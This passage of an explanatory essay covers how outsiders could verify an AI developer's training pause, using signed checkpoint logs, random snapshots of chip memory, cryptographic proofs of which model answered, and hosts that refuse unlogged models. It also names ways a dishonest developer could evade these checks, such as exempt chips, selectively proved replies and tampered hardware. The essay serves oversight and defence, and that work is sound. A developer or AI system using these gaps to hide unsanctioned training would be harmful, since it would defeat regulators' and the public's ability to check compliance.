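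Advocates of such systems acknowledge this gap. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashes of their training records but says this would not prove that they had no undisclosed models. Karamuk and colleagues say that a random sample shows the quality of the listed items but not whether the list is complete, and that election audits leave completeness to a separate check. Baker and colleagues likewise treat checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones as separate goals. A perfect log could meet only the first goal.

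The main reply is that a log makes lying riskier even when nobody can detect the lie at the time. A company has much less room to reinterpret a signed statement that it has 20 runs above 10^23 FLOP, with the final checkpoint of each, than a blog post saying it has "paused frontier training", and it cannot edit the signed statement. Chou and colleagues similarly argue that fabrication in audits can bring severe penalties, while vague descriptions are much safer for a company that wants to mislead.

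Suppose an employee comes forward two years later with internal messages and part of a checkpoint from a run in July. Without a log, the company could say that the run was a minor experiment outside the pause. If there were a log, an auditor or court could check whether the run appears in it and compare the run with the signed count. The leaked checkpoint alone would not prove when it was made, so the case would still depend on the messages, invoices or testimony. But the log would make it much easier to show that the company had made a false statement.

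Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The reply is therefore convincing for a company with hundreds of staff, in a country whose courts would punish a false statement. It is much weaker for a small, loyal team, or for a company whose government wants the secret training to continue.

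A log with a signed count seems better than an unsupported promise, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for checking the chips. The verifier can reduce the danger of false assurance by stating exactly what it examined, such as "We opened 5 of the 20 declared runs, chosen at random, and found no violation," rather than claiming to have verified the pause, which it could not defend.

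## Tying log entries to chips and to the model in use

Because the developer writes every entry in a checkpoint log, it can leave out a training run. To notice the omission, the verifier needs evidence that isn't selected by the developer. A secret run has to use chips, and a secretly trained model earns little money until customers use it. The verifier can therefore check what was in the chips' memory during the summer and which model produces the answers customers receive in September.

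### Snapshots from the chips

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so the developer spreads its weights over many chips, which update them at every training step. Each chip therefore holds a current piece of the model. Shavit's 2023 proposal uses these pieces as a record of what the chips were doing:

1. At every clock cycle, there is a tiny chance that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the work and briefly freezes the chip.
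2. The firmware copies the weights in the chip's memory to the host computer, and the developer keeps the copy in its own storage.
3. The firmware hashes the same weights. It either stores the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt.
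4. The developer gives the verifier the hash of a training record that explains the snapshot.
5. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips and reads their hashes. The two sides then check, by re-running parts of the training, that the record leads to the weights in the snapshot.

The random timing keeps the developer from swapping in fake weights just before a snapshot.

The training data, settings and random seed almost entirely determine the millions or billions of numbers in a snapshot, so an invented record is very unlikely to lead to them by accident. Shavit leaves open how hard it would be to construct a false record on purpose. He suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, since the developer has to commit to its record first.

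A checkpoint log would narrow the developer's options further. Suppose a chip takes a snapshot of its model weights at 14:20 on 9 July, and the developer says the chip was working on a permitted run with hourly entries. The verifier can start from that run's 14:00 checkpoint, re-run 20 minutes of training, and compare the result with the stored snapshot, allowing for hardware noise. If no logged run produces the weights in the snapshot, the developer has left a run out of the log.

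Chips that only serve customers hold fixed weights, and Shavit considers this one of the easier cases to verify. During a real pause, snapshots taken from these chips in June and August should match the same model.

### How many chips to inspect

The verifier does not need to inspect every chip, because a large run uses many of them and one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit gives this formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

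s ≥ [ ln(1 − p) / ln( 1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)) ) ] × Tm / T

- s is the number of chips to inspect per period.
- p is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run.
- H is the amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which a run counts as large.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- T is the length of the run in days, and Tm is the length of the monitoring period.
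- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

The fraction H/aTC is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a given chip took at least one snapshot during the period. Their product is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run.

One row of Shavit's table covers a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. Shavit says this requires 60 inspections a year. The formula gives about 45 a year for a 30-day run and 59 for a year-long one, so his figure is slightly cautious. A 30-day run of this size would occupy about 49,000 of the chips, and 95% of those would have taken a snapshot, so nearly half of the developer's chips would hold evidence of the run.

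Small runs are much harder to find. A 30-day run the size of GPT-3's would need only about 121 of the 100,000 chips, and Shavit's table lists 24,300 inspections a year to find it, compared with 771 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP.

With the formula, Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP, because any snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run could equally come from a permitted run that stopped there. A verifier that wants to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP should therefore set H to 5 × 10^25 and accept about twice as many inspections.

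Several developers could also each lend a few chips to a shared run. To catch this, an international verifier would have to treat all their chips as a single pool. Shavit estimated that finding runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

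### How ready the hardware is

A developer can study and modify its own chips for as long as it likes, and Shavit accepts that a skilled attacker could then defeat the firmware's protections. His design therefore relies on inspectors, who check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. They also need a complete list of the developer's chips, because a random sample cannot include undeclared ones. Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. He counted fewer than two dozen factories able to make suitable chips in 2023, which makes such a directory more practical than it sounds.

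Other parts of the design are less settled. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, and different training programs put them in different places. It also can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, Shavit says, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor. This is a serious gap in the June case, since the developer could do its summer training on the exempt chips. The design also can't cover hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023, as many lack the necessary security features. And if the verifier suspects the chipmaker of helping the developer, it has to check the firmware itself for hidden ways to turn off the snapshots.

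Later work has defined these problems more precisely but has not solved them. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies in their survey had yet to be built or stress-tested. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a reference design that ties each computing job to particular hardware and a particular time. Its author invites critics to look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

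With remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and an outsider checks the signature. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this is available on modern processors and some AI chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the vendor's guarantee for the H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion may be acceptable to a customer worried about a careless supplier, but it is a more serious problem when a developer is suspected of breaking its pause, because the developer owns the chips and has months to tamper with them.

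### Proving which model produced a reply

The workshop report is more optimistic about proving which version of a model is running. It describes this as feasible with current methods and useful to developers, who want to know if someone has tampered with their models. In November 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve, which proves cryptographically that a committed model produced a particular reply.

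The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then attaches a proof to a reply, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these figures from Anthropic's test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters:

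| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, then good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Size of each proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead of producing proofs | About 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations use. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the prototype also works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token, and that it hides the weights but not the model's architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, neither Anthropic nor other developers had plans to use it at the time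 of publication.

Combined with a dated log, a system like this could catch a backdated release. Suppose the developer in the June case had put a FlashProve commitment in its 26 May entry. In September, a customer could check that the model behind a reply was the one committed in May. If the developer was instead serving a model trained over the summer, it could not produce valid proofs for that model's replies. With an ordinary hash, only a verifier who receives the model file could make this check.

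The log would also help FlashProve. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers have to get the commitment from someone they trust, because a dishonest provider could give them the commitment for a cheaper model. A public log shows everyone the same commitment, with the developer's signature and an outside date.

The developer would have to prepare the commitment in May, since it differs from the entry's ordinary hash. The developer would also need a new commitment after 16 million requests. The new one would have a later date, so the developer would have to show that both commitments cover the same weights, perhaps by opening them privately to a verifier.

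None of this applies to a model that the developer uses only internally. If the developer trained all summer and used the resulting model only for its own research, customers would still receive valid proofs from the May model, and only evidence from the chips could reveal the newer one.

### When an honest reply fails the check

FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring next token. Developers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, and the two versions sometimes choose different tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's measurements, in which the top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match in full about once in 1,100 times if the mismatches were independent. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched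 at every position.

For this reason, a developer usually could not prove an ordinary reply later. It would have to generate the reply with the whole-number version from the start, and would then know which requests somebody planned to check. A dishonest developer could answer those requests with the May model and all others with the summer-trained one. FlashProve also has a looser test that accepts some mismatches, but Ticong explains that passing it does not establish how the text was generated.

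Solberg's own system, Sable, avoids the problem by serving the whole-number version to everyone. Its proofs also cover random sampling and the point where the reply stops. But customers would get a slightly different model. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the whole-number version's top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so Sable suits only open models.

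*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the serving system unchanged. The developer commits to the weights and number formats it actually uses, records intermediate results while the model answers requests, and later proves a random sample of the calculations to within a rounding tolerance. Tests on five models produced no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. At the default settings, a developer could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass, so the check would catch a whole request sent to a different model but not subtler changes. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is far from frontier scale. Proving a sample for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes on a GPU.

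### Phones that refuse unlogged servers

Even a reliable proof that is easy to produce is useful only if someone requires it. Certificate logs work because browsers reject unlogged certificates, and Apple has built a similar rule into its devices. When a request to Apple's AI features needs a larger model than the device can run, the device sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers.

Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version and list each one in an append-only log. The user's device sends data only to a server that can cryptographically attest that it is running listed software. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has released the source code of Thimble, the software that enforces this on the device. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check that the log is consistent, download each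 listed version and run it on a Mac.

The rule gives Apple a reason to log every version it wants to use, because a server running unlogged software receives no requests. Users do not have to understand the log or check it themselves.

A model developer could copy much of this, but Apple had an easier task. It makes both the device and the server, so it could introduce the rule on both sides at once. It can also publish the software for inspection, while a developer with a closed model can publish only a commitment. The rule covers only servers that devices contact, so Apple could still run unlogged software on other machines, just as a developer could train and use an unlogged model internally.

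### Who could refuse an unlogged model

**Customers** could have their software reject replies from models without a log entry. Large businesses have some reason to do so, since they may have tested and approved one version of a model and do not want another. They could limit the extra computation by asking for proofs of only a few replies. If the developer had to prove one request in a thousand, FlashProve's 72-fold overhead would add about 7% to its GPU time for processing prompts. The proof system would have to work on ordinary replies, because the developer must not know in advance which ones it will have to prove. But most customers only care whether they get the model they paid for, and would probably accept a better unlogged model even if the developer had trained it during a pause.

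**Cloud hosts** are in a stronger position because they can check the weights before the model starts. The developer gives the host the salt and hashes needed to match the weights to the log entry, and the host hashes the file as it loads. Sixteen of the 16-core server processors mentioned earlier would need about five seconds to hash 2 TB of weights, plus the time to read the file. This takes far less computation than proving replies. A developer that does not want to show the host its weights could use a protected server. Anthropic describes a set of tools called Confidential Inference, which makes data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, and gives protecting model weights as one reason to use it. There, the developer's decryption key could be available only to servers that had found the model in the log.

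Hosts could apply the same condition to training by refusing to rent out thousands of chips for a run the developer has not registered. This would cover some internal models that customers never see. But a host that depends on a developer's business may not want to turn it away, and a developer with its own data centres has no outside host.

**Regulators** could make the rule apply to everyone. According to Infobae, one of Anthropic's proposed uses for FlashProve is to support regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. A regulator could require a log entry before any release, let cloud hosts do the routine checking, and send its own inspectors to developers that host their own models. It could also extend the rule to internal use, but would need chip inspections or whistleblowers to enforce that.

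Legally requiring cloud hosts to do the check looks like the most practical starting point. The check uses ordinary hashing, and the law would protect a host from losing business to a less careful competitor. Customers or safety testers could later request proof at random to see whether hosts were complying.

### Quantized and patched models

A strict rule would also block many releases by honest developers, because a model that the developer has quantized (rounded to a shorter format) or patched no longer matches its May entry. For example, FlashProve's test used a third-party 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which would not have matched an entry for Meta's original.

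The developer can solve this by logging each change as a derivation, an entry that identifies the earlier model, the new one and the steps between them. In the June case, the September model might have three:

| Change | What the developer logs | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| May checkpoint to patched model | Data, settings and checkpoints for the 600 steps of safety fixes | Re-runs the 600 steps |
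| Patched model to 4-bit version | The conversion program, its settings and any random seed | Runs the conversion again and compares the hashes |
| 4-bit version to FlashProve commitment | The random values used to hide the weights | Recomputes the commitment |

In Solberg's system, a fixed program converts the 16-bit checkpoint into the whole-number model, so the conversion can give the same result every time. That result may depend on the seed, because part of the method applies a random rotation to the weights. A proof about the whole-number model would establish nothing about the original checkpoint unless the conversion could be checked.

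These checks require the developer to open both models to a verifier. *ZKPROV* (2025) points to a more private method. It includes a zero-knowledge proof that adding committed weight differences to a base model produces the derived model. But any two models of the same shape have such differences, including the May model and one the developer trained in secret all summer. The proof would also need to show, for example, that the differences came from 600 steps on the committed safety data.

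Logging takes only seconds, so a developer can log even an urgent patch before it goes live, and the verifier can examine the patch later. The compute used for patches would still count towards the total for the model's whole history, as it would for any run split into parts.
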